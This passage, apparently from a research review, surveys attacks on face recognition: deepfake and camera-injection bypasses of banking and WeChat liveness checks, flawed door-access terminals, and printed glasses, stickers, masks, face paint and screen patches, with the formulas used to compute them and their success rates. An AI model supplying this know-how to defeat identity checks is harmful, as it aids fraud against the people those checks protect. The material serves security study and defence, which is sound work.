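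OpenGov Asia reports that the Hong Kong team notified the software companies and recommended improvements. Zhang and colleagues followed the repairs more closely. Their account of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, shows how hard these flaws can be to fix. After the first report, WeChat began uploading a video along with the pictures, and its server confirmed that both showed the same face. But the server didn't check whether the video showed a living person, so the researchers got through again with a video made from one photograph. WeChat then added a server check based on random colours reflected from the face, but the researchers found that they could make the colours predictable and prepare the reflections in advance.

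After a third round of repairs, they found these attacks very hard to carry out. A hijacked camera and a good enough video could still work in theory, because the app ran on a phone the attacker controlled.

The project led to 14 entries in China's national vulnerability database, and vendors had fixed all the flaws described in the paper by the time it appeared in 2023. Most vendors strengthened their existing checks, filtered out suspicious requests or asked for a second form of proof. Few moved the process into secure hardware, which most phones didn't support for cameras.

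### Door terminals and their servers

Companies also use face recognition to open doors. *Identified and Authorized*, a 2020 report by Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues from the security company Trend Micro, examined four access-control devices made by ZKTeco, Hikvision, Telpo and Megvii. Three recognised faces on the device and used a server mainly for management, while the fourth sent its pictures to a server for recognition.

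The most serious weaknesses were in how the devices and servers identified each other. One device communicated with its server without encryption and proved its identity with a code that didn't seem to expire. Anyone who could read the network traffic could copy the code and then register a new user or make someone an administrator. The server then passed the change on to the other doors. On another device, information printed on the casing was enough to obtain the administrator's password.

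An attacker who can enrol their own face does not need to imitate anyone else's. The recogniser works correctly but admits someone who should not have been enrolled, and better liveness detection would not prevent this.

All four devices exposed personal information, and the researchers found ways to add an unauthorised user on three of them. They couldn't do this on the fourth because its data format was undocumented, but they could still collect users' details and pictures from its network traffic.

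Attackers could bypass Megvii's system without showing a face. When its server recognised a user, it sent an instruction to a relay near the door, and the relay accepted the same instruction from anyone on the local network. Megvii fixed this in its August 2020 production line after Trend Micro reported it, but that change wouldn't by itself repair gates that customers had already installed. Trend Micro's report doesn't mention fixes for the other weaknesses or by the other manufacturers.

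Ciancaglini and colleagues also tried a simple presentation attack, using a photograph of a registered user on a phone screen. One terminal opened for the photograph, but only with two of the nine phone models they tried. A printed photo is simpler still, and it unlocked 133 of the 208 phones that the consumer group Which? had tested since October 2022, according to Biometric Update. Someone who steals one of those phones may not need a more complicated method, though the result doesn't show whether a printed photo would fool the separate face checks that banks use to open accounts.

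### The iProov exercise

iProov's red team, a group of employees who act as attackers, used a face swap to pass the identity check of a financial services app. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published the team's case in December 2025.

iProov (2025) describes the method as a combination of widely available programs. The testers collected identity details and high-quality pictures of the victim. One program put the victim's face onto live video of a tester, and others sent the result to an Android phone, where it replaced the camera's picture. The phone was a genuine one without the deep alterations that many security checks look for. The app accepted the video as a live person and verified the false identity.

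This is good evidence that such an attack was possible without a specially altered phone. But PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS records, describes only one success and omits the product's name and the number of failed attempts. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) adds that the team used a simulated account application in a test environment, so the exercise doesn't show whether a bank's other fraud controls would have stopped the attack later.

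The exercise was also older than the announcement suggests. PromptRiskDB dates it to 1 October 2024, more than 14 months before iProov publicised it.

iProov sells a defence against this kind of attack. Its announcement called the ATLAS publication independent validation and urged organisations to choose suppliers tested against a European specification for injection attacks. Two months later the company announced that its own product had received a high-level certification under that specification, according to InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* (2026). The commercial interest doesn't make the demonstration false, but it gave iProov a reason to publicise a success and little reason to publish a list of products that had resisted.

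### What the World Economic Forum found

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) gives a less dramatic picture of the available tools. Researchers led by Banco Santander and the cybersecurity company Group-IB gathered 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera injection tools discussed or advertised on criminal forums, messaging channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

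Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools worked in real time, and three of those offered a way to feed video into a live check, such as a virtual camera. Six of the 17 used methods that preserved subtle expressions. Only two had improved blending or handling of poor light, and they worked mainly on still or recorded material. Most of the tools were meant for entertainment or creative work.

These findings rest on the tools' own documentation and websites, whose claims the researchers did not test. A seller might exaggerate how well a tool works, which would make the threat look larger than it is. But the maker of an entertainment program has no reason to advertise that it can fool a bank, so the documentation might also leave out useful capabilities. Five tools appeared to offer real-time swapping, but the true number could be higher or lower.

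The eight injection tools also performed poorly, and the review concludes that most seemed unable to defeat modern systems reliably. Three could handle live video. Most struggled to keep the picture in sync with unpredictable instructions, and half required the user to remove the phone's built-in restrictions, which leaves traces that an app can look for. Some could get past browser-based checks, but they generally failed against apps with built-in integrity checks and unpredictable prompts. The review gives no success rates, and the researchers did not test every tool against every commercial product.

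### How both can be right

iProov showed that one combination of tools got past one app. The World Economic Forum judged how well a collection of tools would usually perform. A single success is enough to prove that an attack is possible, but it doesn't make the attack reliable.

Suppose a method succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

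1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Neither source gives a success rate, but if the method worked, for example, one time in 20, a team that tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The team could then truthfully report that it had defeated the check, even though the method was unreliable. One success in 20 might be enough for a criminal who wants to open many accounts, unless the bank notices the 19 failures.

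The results also depend on the target. iProov's testers needed only one app that their method could defeat, and that app may have lacked the integrity checks that stopped most of the tools in the review. Criminals can also look for the bank with the weakest checks. The failure of most tools against modern systems is little reassurance to a bank whose own check runs in a browser.

The review may also understate what attackers can do by combining programs. It counted three face-swapping tools that could feed video into a live check on their own, but iProov's team used separate programs to swap the face and replace the camera. The five real-time swappers and the three injection tools that could handle live video make 15 possible pairs, though some wouldn't work together and others would be too slow.

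iProov and the World Economic Forum disagree about active liveness checks. iProov calls them particularly vulnerable because deepfakes can now reproduce the requested movements. The Forum recommends random prompts and changing light because they expose delays in the fake video. They probably disagree because the result depends on whether the system measures those delays. A live face swap will turn its head when prompted, but late. A system that checks only for the movement will accept the swap, while one that also measures the delay may catch it, though this becomes less likely as the tools get faster.

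The two sources cover nearly the same period, since iProov's exercise took place while the review was collecting tools, and both are now fairly old for a fast-moving subject. In August 2026, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) reported the discovery of another toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear to come from a live camera. The discovery doesn't show how often the toolkit works, but a bank can't use the review's sample to judge how its check would fare against tools that appeared after April 2025.

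## Laboratory experiments with printed glasses, stickers and masks

Most of the weaknesses that security testers found let attackers insert false data behind the lens. Academic researchers have separately studied attacks that change only what a person wears. Much of this work builds on paper eyeglass frames from 2016. Developers have since replaced the models that those frames and their early successors defeated, so the success rates are out of date, but researchers still compute adversarial patterns in much the same way.

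### Why an invisible change fails in print

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first let a computer change any pixel of a face in a digital image. They had white-box access to a model trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. They used three photographs of each of 20 people, and every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded. The changes were probably too faint to see, averaging 1.7 per face pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

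The team also measured how much printing and scanning changes a pattern. The average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the change that had fooled the model. Printing would therefore obscure such a pattern, even if someone could apply it exactly to their own skin.

So the team stopped trying to make the pattern invisible. They confined it to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change as much as necessary. An onlooker would see the pattern but might assume the wearer liked unusual glasses. In digital tests, the frames still produced dodging every time and impersonation in at least 92% of attempts.

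### How the computer chooses the colours

The attacker wants frames that fool the model, don't depend on one lucky photograph and can come out of an ordinary printer. Sharif and colleagues combined these aims into a single quantity for the computer to minimise. For impersonation, it is

Σ_{x ∈ X} loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where r is the pattern on the frames, X is a set of photographs of the wearer, f is the recognition model and t is the person to impersonate. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much weight smoothness and printability get compared with fooling the model.

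The classification loss gets smaller as the model gives the target a higher probability. The sum covers all 30 to 50 photographs that the team took of the wearer, because a pattern computed from one photograph may depend on a chance detail, such as a slight turn of the head. For dodging, the team replaced t with the wearer's own identity and reversed the sign of the loss, so the computer looked for frames that made the right answer as unlikely as possible.

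TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the colour changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ_{i,j} √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²)

Frames in one flat colour score zero, and frames that alternate between black and white at every pixel score very high. Cameras don't capture such sharp changes in colour accurately, so a pattern that relies on them would probably fail once photographed. Smooth patterns also look more like something a person might buy.

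NPS is the non-printability score. A printer can't produce every colour that a screen can. The team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the colours that came out to a representative set P of 30. The score for a pixel with colour q is

NPS(q) = Π_{p ∈ P} |q − p|

This multiplies the distances from q to each printable colour. If q matches any of them, the product is zero. A colour far from all 30 gets a large score. The score for the frames is the sum of the scores of their pixels.

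The computer starts with frames of a single colour. It then uses the model's gradients to adjust the pixels and lower the total, repeating this up to 300 times. At each step it also shifts and tilts the frames slightly, because glasses sit a little differently each time they are worn. The calculation took about 4.4 hours on a laptop and printing a frame cost about 22 cents, but the method also required white-box access to the model, which was harder to meet.

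### Three wearers in a windowless room

For the physical tests, the team trained two more models, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both groups included the three wearers, who were the paper's first three authors. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

These models divided a total probability of 100% among the people they had been trained on and identified the face as whoever received the largest share. Most current systems instead compare embeddings with a stored picture. Sharif and colleagues counted dodging as successful when the model identified the wearer as anyone else. By this measure, dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of images, depending on the wearer and the model.

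With frames of ordinary size, one wearer did not dodge the 10-person model in any image. The team suspected that the model had learned to associate glasses with this wearer, the only person who wore them in the training photographs. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised the wearer's success rate to 80% but were easier to notice.

Impersonation results varied much more. The team picked each target at random. The table lists all six pairs, with the wearers labelled A, B and C.

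| People the model knew | Wearer | Target | Images matched to the target | Images also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the effect of a confidence threshold. Without one, the model always picks the person with the highest probability, so it can identify an attacker as the target even when the target's probability is low. For the 10-person model, the team accepted the top answer only if its probability was above 0.85. This eliminated false acceptances of people who weren't trying to deceive the model, which still accepted the right person 92.3% of the time.

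When wearer C posed as Clive Owen, the model assigned Owen an average probability of only 0.33. Owen was sometimes the top match, but never with a high enough probability to pass the threshold. The average for John Malkovich was 0.99, so the threshold made no difference in his case.

An operator can't stop all impersonation by raising the threshold, because the system would then reject too many correct matches. For the 143-person model, the team chose a threshold of 0.90, which left a false acceptance rate of 0.4%. Lowering that rate to zero would have cut correct acceptances from 92% to 41%, which the team considered too low to be usable.

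The study didn't apply a threshold to dodging, where it would have helped the attacker. With one, a wearer would escape whenever the probability of their own identity fell below 0.85, even if it remained the highest. On the other hand, the study counted being mistaken for another enrolled person as dodging. On a police watchlist, that mistake could set off an alert under the wrong name, so the wearer might still be stopped.

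The team also tried to prevent faces from being detected at all by Viola-Jones, an older detector then in wide use. With changes to the face, the detector missed 19 of 20 digital images. When the team first added accessories such as a wig, a winter hat or bright contact lenses, it missed all 20, with much smaller changes to each pixel. The team didn't test this with real objects.

### Frames that look like real glasses

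The 2016 frames were smooth and printable, but nothing in the calculation made them look like glasses that anyone sells. The same four researchers addressed this in work from 2018, which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) published as *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. They collected 8,340 pictures of real eyeglasses and trained one neural network, the generator, to produce similar designs. Another network, the discriminator, learned to tell the real designs from the generated ones. The generator had to minimise

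Loss_G − κ · Σ_z Loss_F(x + G(z))

where z is a random list of 25 numbers and G(z) is the design that the generator makes from it. Loss_G is low when the discriminator takes the design for a real one, and Loss_F is high when the design makes the recognition model err. A trained generator can turn out many different pairs, so a defender can't just learn to spot one pattern.

While preparing the models, the team found that ordinary-looking generated glasses, with no adversarial purpose, were enough to dodge one 143-person model in 27% of digital tests. The team thought this was because some people never wore glasses in the training photographs. Adding pictures with glasses to the training data reduced the figure to about 5%. The 2016 models hadn't had this extra training, and the 2016 paper reports no test with plain frames, so some of the dodging it reports may have come from the glasses themselves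 and not from the pattern.

The new physical tests again used three of the authors as subjects. They covered four models and more head movement, with about 75 video frames per attack. Dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average, and in 81% in the worst case. The team's 2016 method averaged 67% when they repeated the test with it.

Nearly all of the old method's failures came from one person, an author who had needed larger eyeglass frames in 2016. For that wearer, the old method failed in every video frame against three of the four models and succeeded in 36% against the fourth. For the other two wearers, it worked about 95% of the time. With only three people, the average depends mostly on how many of them are difficult cases.

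Impersonation succeeded in 68% of video frames on average, compared with 31% for the old method, but this covers only the targets the team settled on. When an impersonation failed, usually because the printer couldn't reproduce the design's extreme colours, the team picked another target at random. It tried 22 targets to get 12 successes, one of which matched in only 3% of video frames. With confidence thresholds, the success rate for four of the 12 fell to zero. Switching targets is an option for an attacker who doesn't care whom they impersonate, but not for someone trying to get into a particular person's account.

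The team used a lamp and a dimmer to vary the light from roughly that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Dodging succeeded in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%, but only after the team had modelled how the printed colours would change with the light. Without that step, one wearer's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. The wearers didn't vary their pose in these tests, so the study didn't measure how well the glasses work when the light and the angle change together.

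Turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the attacker's odds of success against one of the two families of models, but tilting it up or down by 10 degrees tripled them against the other. A guard who makes people look straight at the camera might therefore help or hinder the attacker, depending on the software.

### One design for many wearers, and a detector

Computing a new pattern for every wearer is slow and requires photographs of each. Sharif and colleagues therefore trained generators on pictures of up to 100 people and tested the resulting designs on people whose pictures they hadn't used. A set of ten designs let 92% of those people dodge one 143-person model and 94% dodge another. Even five designs based on five people worked for more than half of those tested.

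These were digital tests, and a person counted as a success if any design in the set worked for them. The team also chose the sets that did best on the test photographs, which probably made the percentages somewhat too high. Still, the result suggests that someone could sell ready-made frames to strangers, though each buyer would have to find out which pair worked for them.

The team also tested a defence, a neural network trained to detect adversarial images. It caught every attack on 20 new people and raised no false alarms. The team then added the detector to the generator's objective, so that the frames had to fool both networks at once. Dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts against the smaller model and 90% against the larger. The detector's perfect score therefore did not carry over to attacks designed to evade it. These tests were digital,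 and the attacker knew the internals of both the detector and the recogniser.

Fooling the detector made the frames look less natural. In an online study, 301 people judged whether pictures of frames showed real or computer-generated designs. They labelled real designs as real 61% of the time, generated frames 49% of the time, and generated frames that also had to fool the detector 43% of the time. Among frames made for the physical tests, they labelled those from the new method as real 45% of the time and those from the 2016 method 34% of the time. The participants saw flat pictures of glasses, so the study doesn't establish whether a guard would notice the frames on someone's face.

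### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, replaced the cut-out frames with a simple rectangle of printed paper stuck to a knitted or cloth hat. Their target was a public version of ArcFace, a model that produces embeddings, so they minimised the cosine similarity directly:

cos(e, e₀) + λ · TV(s)

Here e is the embedding of the face with the sticker, e₀ is the embedding of an ordinary photograph of the same person, and s is the sticker. They left out the printability score because it had made no difference in their experiments. A flat sticker bends around the forehead and tilts with the hat, so they simulated the bend as a parabola, added the tilt and varied both slightly at each step.

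The computed stickers often looked like raised eyebrows. The two researchers suggest that this is because eyebrows are among the face's most important features, and the stickers could only go above the real ones. Stickers worked better the lower they sat, so the wearers pulled their hats down to their eyes.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 each tried a sticker computed for them. In most cases, the similarity to the wearer's own photograph fell by more than 0.5, and it ended above 0.2 for only one person. Komkov and Petiushko didn't report a success rate, because suitable thresholds for this model ranged from 0.328 to 0.823 depending on how many false matches an operator would tolerate. Nine of the ten wearers would have gone unrecognised even at the lowest threshold.

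Similarity scores dropped least for the two children under ten, but their scores were also lower to begin with. A low starting score leaves less room for a drop, which is a reason to look at the final similarity as well.

Four of the ten also posed with their heads tilted or turned and under different lights. The stickers worked best when the head leaned forward, which shows the camera more of the sticker, and gradually became less effective as the wearer looked up. Many surveillance cameras hang above head height, which could help the wearer. Komkov and Petiushko warn against firm conclusions from such a small group. They also compared the sticker only with a bare hat. They photographed each person with a blank white sticker to find its position but don't report the similarity scores, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from covering the forehead.

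### A mask tested on thirty people

The pandemic gave researchers a larger surface to print on, the face mask, which briefly looked normal almost everywhere. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) computed a single pattern for all wearers instead of one for each. They used a three-dimensional model to fit the mask to the faces in 500 photographs of 100 people, and minimised the average similarity between the masked faces and the correct identities, again with a term for smoothness.

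Their physical test resembles a watchlist more closely than those in the other studies. Fifteen men and fifteen women walked along a corridor past a network camera, once in each of several masks and once without a mask. All 30 were enrolled in the system. The team set the similarity threshold at 0.38, which gave a false acceptance rate of 1%. To avoid false alarms, the system identified a person only if it recognised them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive video frames.

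With the patterned fabric mask, the system identified one person out of 30, which the paper gives as 3.34%. With each of the other masks, it identified at least 25 out of 30, or 83.34%. The other masks included a plain blue medical mask, a mask with random colours and masks printed with the lower half of a man's or woman's face. The comparison rules out the possibility that any mask would have had the same effect as the patterned one.

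In single video frames, however, the system recognised people 75% of the time without a mask, 53% with the blue mask, around 30% with the printed faces and about 5% with the adversarial pattern. The printed faces hid people in most frames but still failed to protect them. The recognised frames presumably came in runs, perhaps as the person neared the camera, and one run was enough to identify them. A disguise that works in 70% of frames can therefore be nearly useless against a system that films someone walking the length of a corridor.

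The 3.34% identification rate is also imprecise, because it represents one person in 30. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%, though even 17% would be far below the rate for the other masks.

Zolfi and colleagues had also built their mask for a model that they could inspect and that was not designed for masked faces. They partly made up for this by adding pictures with digitally drawn masks to each person's enrolment. They also tested a simple defence, in which software draws an ordinary blue mask over whatever mask the person is wearing. This raised the share of recognised frames from 5.7% to 57.3%, about the same as with a real blue mask. The defence works because the pattern is confined to an area that the software can find and cover. Patterns on glasses would be harder to cover because the frames sit next to the eyes.

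### Glasses for infrared cameras

Many face-unlocking systems use near-infrared cameras, which supply their own invisible light and work in the dark. There was some reason to expect these systems to resist printed patterns, because their images vary less with the surrounding light and have only shades of grey, leaving an attacker no colours to manipulate. Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested this expectation in *Accessorize in the Dark*.

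They kept the shape of the 2016 glasses and most of the method but had to redo the printability score. They printed a scale of greys and photographed it in infrared. On a scale of 0 to 255, the camera recorded only values from about 40 to 180, so the new score penalised anything outside that range. For impersonation, they also required the target to beat other candidates by a margin, in case printing weakened the pattern.

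Three people wore the glasses in a dark room, and the researchers took ten pictures for each attack on six models. Dodging succeeded in at least nine of the ten pictures for every attack, and in 98% on average. Impersonation succeeded in 78% on average. One of the six models had extra training to resist such patterns, which lowered impersonation to 37% but left dodging at 97%.

Most of the impersonation attacks behind these averages either always worked or never did. All ten pictures matched the target in 12 of the 18 attacks, and none did in two. The ten pictures show the same person in the same glasses a moment apart, so they mostly repeat the same test. The 37% for the specially trained model is the average of one attack that worked in all ten pictures, one that worked in a single picture and one that never worked. It could easily have been much higher or lower with a different random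 choice of targets.

Cohen and Sharif mention Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello as examples of infrared face recognition, but they tested neither. Their models picked the most similar enrolled person, with no minimum score. Face ID also checks depth. The study still shows that infrared alone is no protection. This fits with CyberArk's unlocking of Windows Hello with a single infrared picture, although that attack replaced the camera and needed no pattern.

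### What the tests leave out

Four of these five studies had only three or ten wearers each, and the 2018 study reused people from the 2016 one. Three successes out of three are weak evidence, because a method that worked for only half the population would still work for all of three random volunteers one time in eight. The volunteers in the eyeglass studies also weren't random. Some were the authors, who knew how the glasses had to sit and were motivated to hold still. A larger group would also show whether age, skin colour or habitually wearing glasses makes a difference. The results for the children in the hat study and for the author who wore glasses suggest that such differences exist.

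All four research teams knew the model they were attacking. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, because a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand a less informed one. But it gives something close to a best-case estimate of an attacker's chances against a commercial product. Attacks on unknown models often succeed less, and in Cohen and Sharif's physical tests, impersonation attacks designed for one of the two main families of models never worked on the other. The models were also getting old. A review by Wang and colleagues of 40 papers published between 2016 and 2024 found that research on these attacks had concentrated on classic models and tended to lag behind the technology.

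Steady lighting removes several problems that a wearer would meet in the street. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) lists some of them: stickers bend and slip, printers and cameras shift the colours, and the wearer's expression and angle change. Small errors in the simulation can matter a great deal. In *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), which also used three people, the results were much weaker when the calculation ignored the curve of the cheek.

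A newer study suggests that a printed pattern can work in daylight. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) printed a grey patch for the forehead and filmed ten people walking towards a camera. They computed the patch using only similarity scores from the ArcFace model, without its gradients. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63% to 67% of video frames indoors and 66% to 72% outdoors. But the participants kept their heads within a range of 15 degrees, and the researchers call the trial a proof of concept.

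Their digital tests also show why a computed patch should be compared with simpler objects. Against ArcFace, the patch succeeded 81% of the time and a plain grey rectangle only 2%. Against the older FaceNet, the patch succeeded 86% of the time, a picture of somebody else's forehead 68%, and the rectangle 16%. Without the forehead picture, readers might have credited the computation with success against FaceNet that an ordinary photograph could mostly have achieved.

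None of the physical tests described here included a liveness check. A check designed to catch photographs and screens might let through a person in printed glasses, because they can blink or turn when asked, but it might react to the glossy paper. The tests also didn't include a human operator or a guard who could ask someone to take off their hat.

Researchers have paid even less attention to the practical side of wearing these objects. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) note the lack of shared tests covering several camera angles, sensor types and lighting conditions. They also found too little work on what happens when an operator changes the threshold, or when a printed object has been worn and washed for a while. Claims that a design is inconspicuous mostly rest on its makers' opinion. The makers of the 2021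 mask, for example, expected it to raise no suspicion because everyone was wearing masks.

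## Trials on systems the attacker could not inspect

The researchers who made the printed glasses, stickers and masks nearly always knew the model they wanted to fool. Someone attacking a commercial product usually has to compute the pattern on other models and rely on it transferring to the product's model. Recent trials show that patterns can transfer, but also that a pattern can lose most of its effect when it is painted or printed instead of applied digitally.

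### Why several models are better than one

Researchers call the models they use for the computation surrogates. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, used three surrogates to design a patch for dodging. Their computer looked for the patch p that minimises

Σ_i cos(F_i(A(x, p)), F_i(x))

where x is a photograph of the wearer, A(x, p) is the same photograph with the patch added, and F_i is the surrogate numbered i, which turns a face into an embedding. Each term is the similarity that one surrogate finds between the wearer with the patch and the wearer without it.

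A patch that exploits a peculiarity of one surrogate lowers only one of the three terms. To lower all three, the computer has to find a patch that works against every surrogate, and a weakness that three models share is more likely to exist in a fourth.

For impersonation, the attacker would instead raise the similarity to the target's embedding, and this should transfer less well. Each network arranges faces differently, so the direction towards the target in one model has no meaning in another. The pattern has to contain something that the unknown model also matches to the target's face. The results for the infrared glasses are consistent with this, since the impersonation designs for one family of models never worked on the other.

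### MITRE's red-team exercise

MITRE's red team tried a transferred pattern on a commercial face identification service. The *Case Studies Page* (2020) of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a forerunner of the ATLAS catalogue, listed the exercise in October 2020.

The team first gathered information about the service's model, then used a valid account to find out which identities the service could return. It built a substitute model from open data and used that model to compute a patch. The computation averaged over many simulated changes in the patch's appearance so that the patch would still work when photographed. The team then submitted images containing the patch through the service's API. According to Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the result was a "targeted misclassification", meaning that the service returned the wrong identity the team wanted.

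That is impersonation, the harder of the two tasks, on a system whose internals the team apparently didn't know. But the record doesn't give a success rate, the number of wearers or the number of targets that the team tried. A longer version, PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, divides the exercise into ten steps and doesn't give a rate either. ("Countermeasures" here means the attacker's equipment. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* defines the term to include printed stickers, disguises and lights that disrupt a camera.)

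Knowing the list of identities may have helped a lot. The 2018 glasses succeeded for only 12 of 22 targets, and a team that can see who is enrolled can look for the easiest match. The record also lists no liveness check or guard. The exercise is therefore good evidence that targeted transfer to a commercial service is possible, but it can't show how often an attacker would succeed.

### Face paint on twenty people

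In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) published much fuller results, including some that are disappointing for their method. They wanted a pattern that people could paint on their faces without special equipment and that would work for everyone.

The patterns were stripes and chevrons, which a computer can describe with a few numbers for width, angle and colour. No stripe could be narrower than a sixteenth of the image, because dozens of fine lines would be tedious to paint on a face. The computer laid each pattern over photographs at 40% opacity and adjusted the numbers to reduce the similarity between painted and unpainted pictures of the same person. In some runs it could use any colour, and in others it had to stay close to a fixed set of colours.

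The team computed patterns on four models and then tested the best patterns on ten. Seven of the ten were convolutional networks, which build up their description of a face from small neighbouring areas. The other three were transformers, a newer design that can directly relate distant parts of the image.

Before painting anyone, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to add the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people. When the edited photographs had the most effective pattern, a set of chevrons, the ten models correctly recognized that two pictures showed the same person in an average of 26.2% of comparisons. If the simulation was right, people wearing the paint would dodge recognition in about three comparisons out of four.

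Three painters then applied the chevrons, a striped pattern and a random pattern to 20 volunteers of African, Asian and European descent. Each pattern took five to ten minutes to apply. The team took 1,120 photographs in all, from two distances and with the head in five positions, and photographed volunteers who normally wear glasses both with and without them.

Mean accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with the random pattern, 82.8% with the stripes and 80.2% with the chevrons. Dodging therefore succeeded in about 20% of comparisons with the chevrons, compared with roughly 5% with the random pattern. The study didn't test impersonation.

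The table gives each model's accuracy with the chevrons.

| Model | Type | Edited photographs | Painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | Convolutional | 36.5% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic faces (SFace) | Convolutional | 4.1% | 68.0% |
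| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | Convolutional | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | Convolutional | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 48.7% | 94.1% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 44.2% | 94.4% |

Five models stayed above 90%, including all three transformers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the resistant models as transformers and larger IResNets, but size doesn't explain the pattern very well. The smallest IResNet did best of all ten models, and the mid-sized one did much worse than the other two.

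The team had computed the chevrons using TransFace, yet the model still recognised the painted volunteers in 90.7% of comparisons. Poor transfer to other models can't explain this, so most of the effect must have been lost between the simulation and the painted face.

One likely reason is that the volunteers were easy to recognise. The team took all the pictures of each person on the same day, in good and consistent light. The paint lowered the similarity scores noticeably, but many started so high that they remained above the threshold. The simulation used photographs from a public collection with more varied lighting and poses, so its scores probably started closer to the threshold.

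The editing software might also have altered the faces beyond adding paint. When the researchers had it redraw the faces without a pattern, the models still recognised almost everyone, but the software may have made larger changes when it also added the paint. Such changes can't be the main reason for the low accuracy, though, because overlaying the flat pattern on photographs, with no generated image, had already given a similar figure of 29.2%.

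The simulation was still useful for ranking the patterns, since the random one came last and the chevrons came first in both tests. It was less reliable for ranking models, since IResNet100 was among the three weakest on edited photographs but came second on real faces. The simulation could help someone choose between two designs, but it would lead them to badly overestimate their chance of going unrecognised.

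The paint might work better against a system that searches a very large list of people, because such a system often needs a strict threshold, which helps a dodger. The researchers set their thresholds on the day to suit the 20 volunteers. Several volunteers, though the researchers don't say how many, also said that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they were painted. The researchers suspect that Face ID uses a strict threshold too, but its checks on depth and attention could also have kept the phones locked.

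The team presents the method as a way to protect privacy at lawful protests and at civil and military parades. The Luxembourg Army funded the research, and the paper also mentions military uses that require inconspicuous colours. Borsukiewicz and colleagues address the risk that criminals might use the paint, and concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. They see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. This seems a fair description, since the paint leaves four comparisons in five unaffected. A painted face could still be useful where the law bans masks.

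### A patch on a phone screen

Leonenkova and colleagues tested their phone-screen attack on a commercial face recognition camera whose model they couldn't inspect. The user holds a phone near the mouth, with the patch shown on its screen. This avoids the colour limits that printing imposed on earlier designs and lets the user switch patterns at once.

The three surrogates accept pictures of only 112 by 112 pixels, a much lower resolution than a phone screen's. The team therefore computed a detailed patch and, at every step, shrank it by replacing each small group of pixels with its median before feeding it to the surrogates. Each patch was made for one person and took ten minutes to an hour to prepare.

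Five volunteers took part, each with five patches per method and five trials per patch. The camera had enrolled all five volunteers, and the researchers counted a dodging attempt as successful when the camera gave an identity other than the volunteer's own. The better version of the new method succeeded 56% of the time. Three earlier methods, including the pattern from the 2021 face mask, succeeded 24% to 28% of the time on the same screen.

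The comparison is a little unfair to the older designs. The mask's makers designed its pattern to cover the lower half of a face, not to fit a flat screen beside the mouth. The differences are also less certain than the number of trials suggests. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the team had counted 25 patches per method rather than 125 separate trials. If so, the new method succeeded with 14 of 25 patches and the best earlier method with 7. With only five people, one unusually easy or difficult face could have changed either count by several patches.

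Against the real camera, the version with the smoothness term did better than the version without it, at 56% compared with 48%. The study presents not needing smooth patterns as an advantage of using a screen, because nothing has to be printed. But the camera still has to photograph the screen, and it may lose very fine detail even if the screen shows it perfectly.

The team notes that the camera still recognised the person when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern in the same position. This suggests that the attack didn't work merely by hiding part of the face, though the team gives no rate for these comparisons. The researchers informed the manufacturer but did not test any special defences. A guard would presumably notice someone holding a glowing phone against their chin, so the method is mainly relevant to unattended cameras.

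### A forehead patch that transferred to an older model

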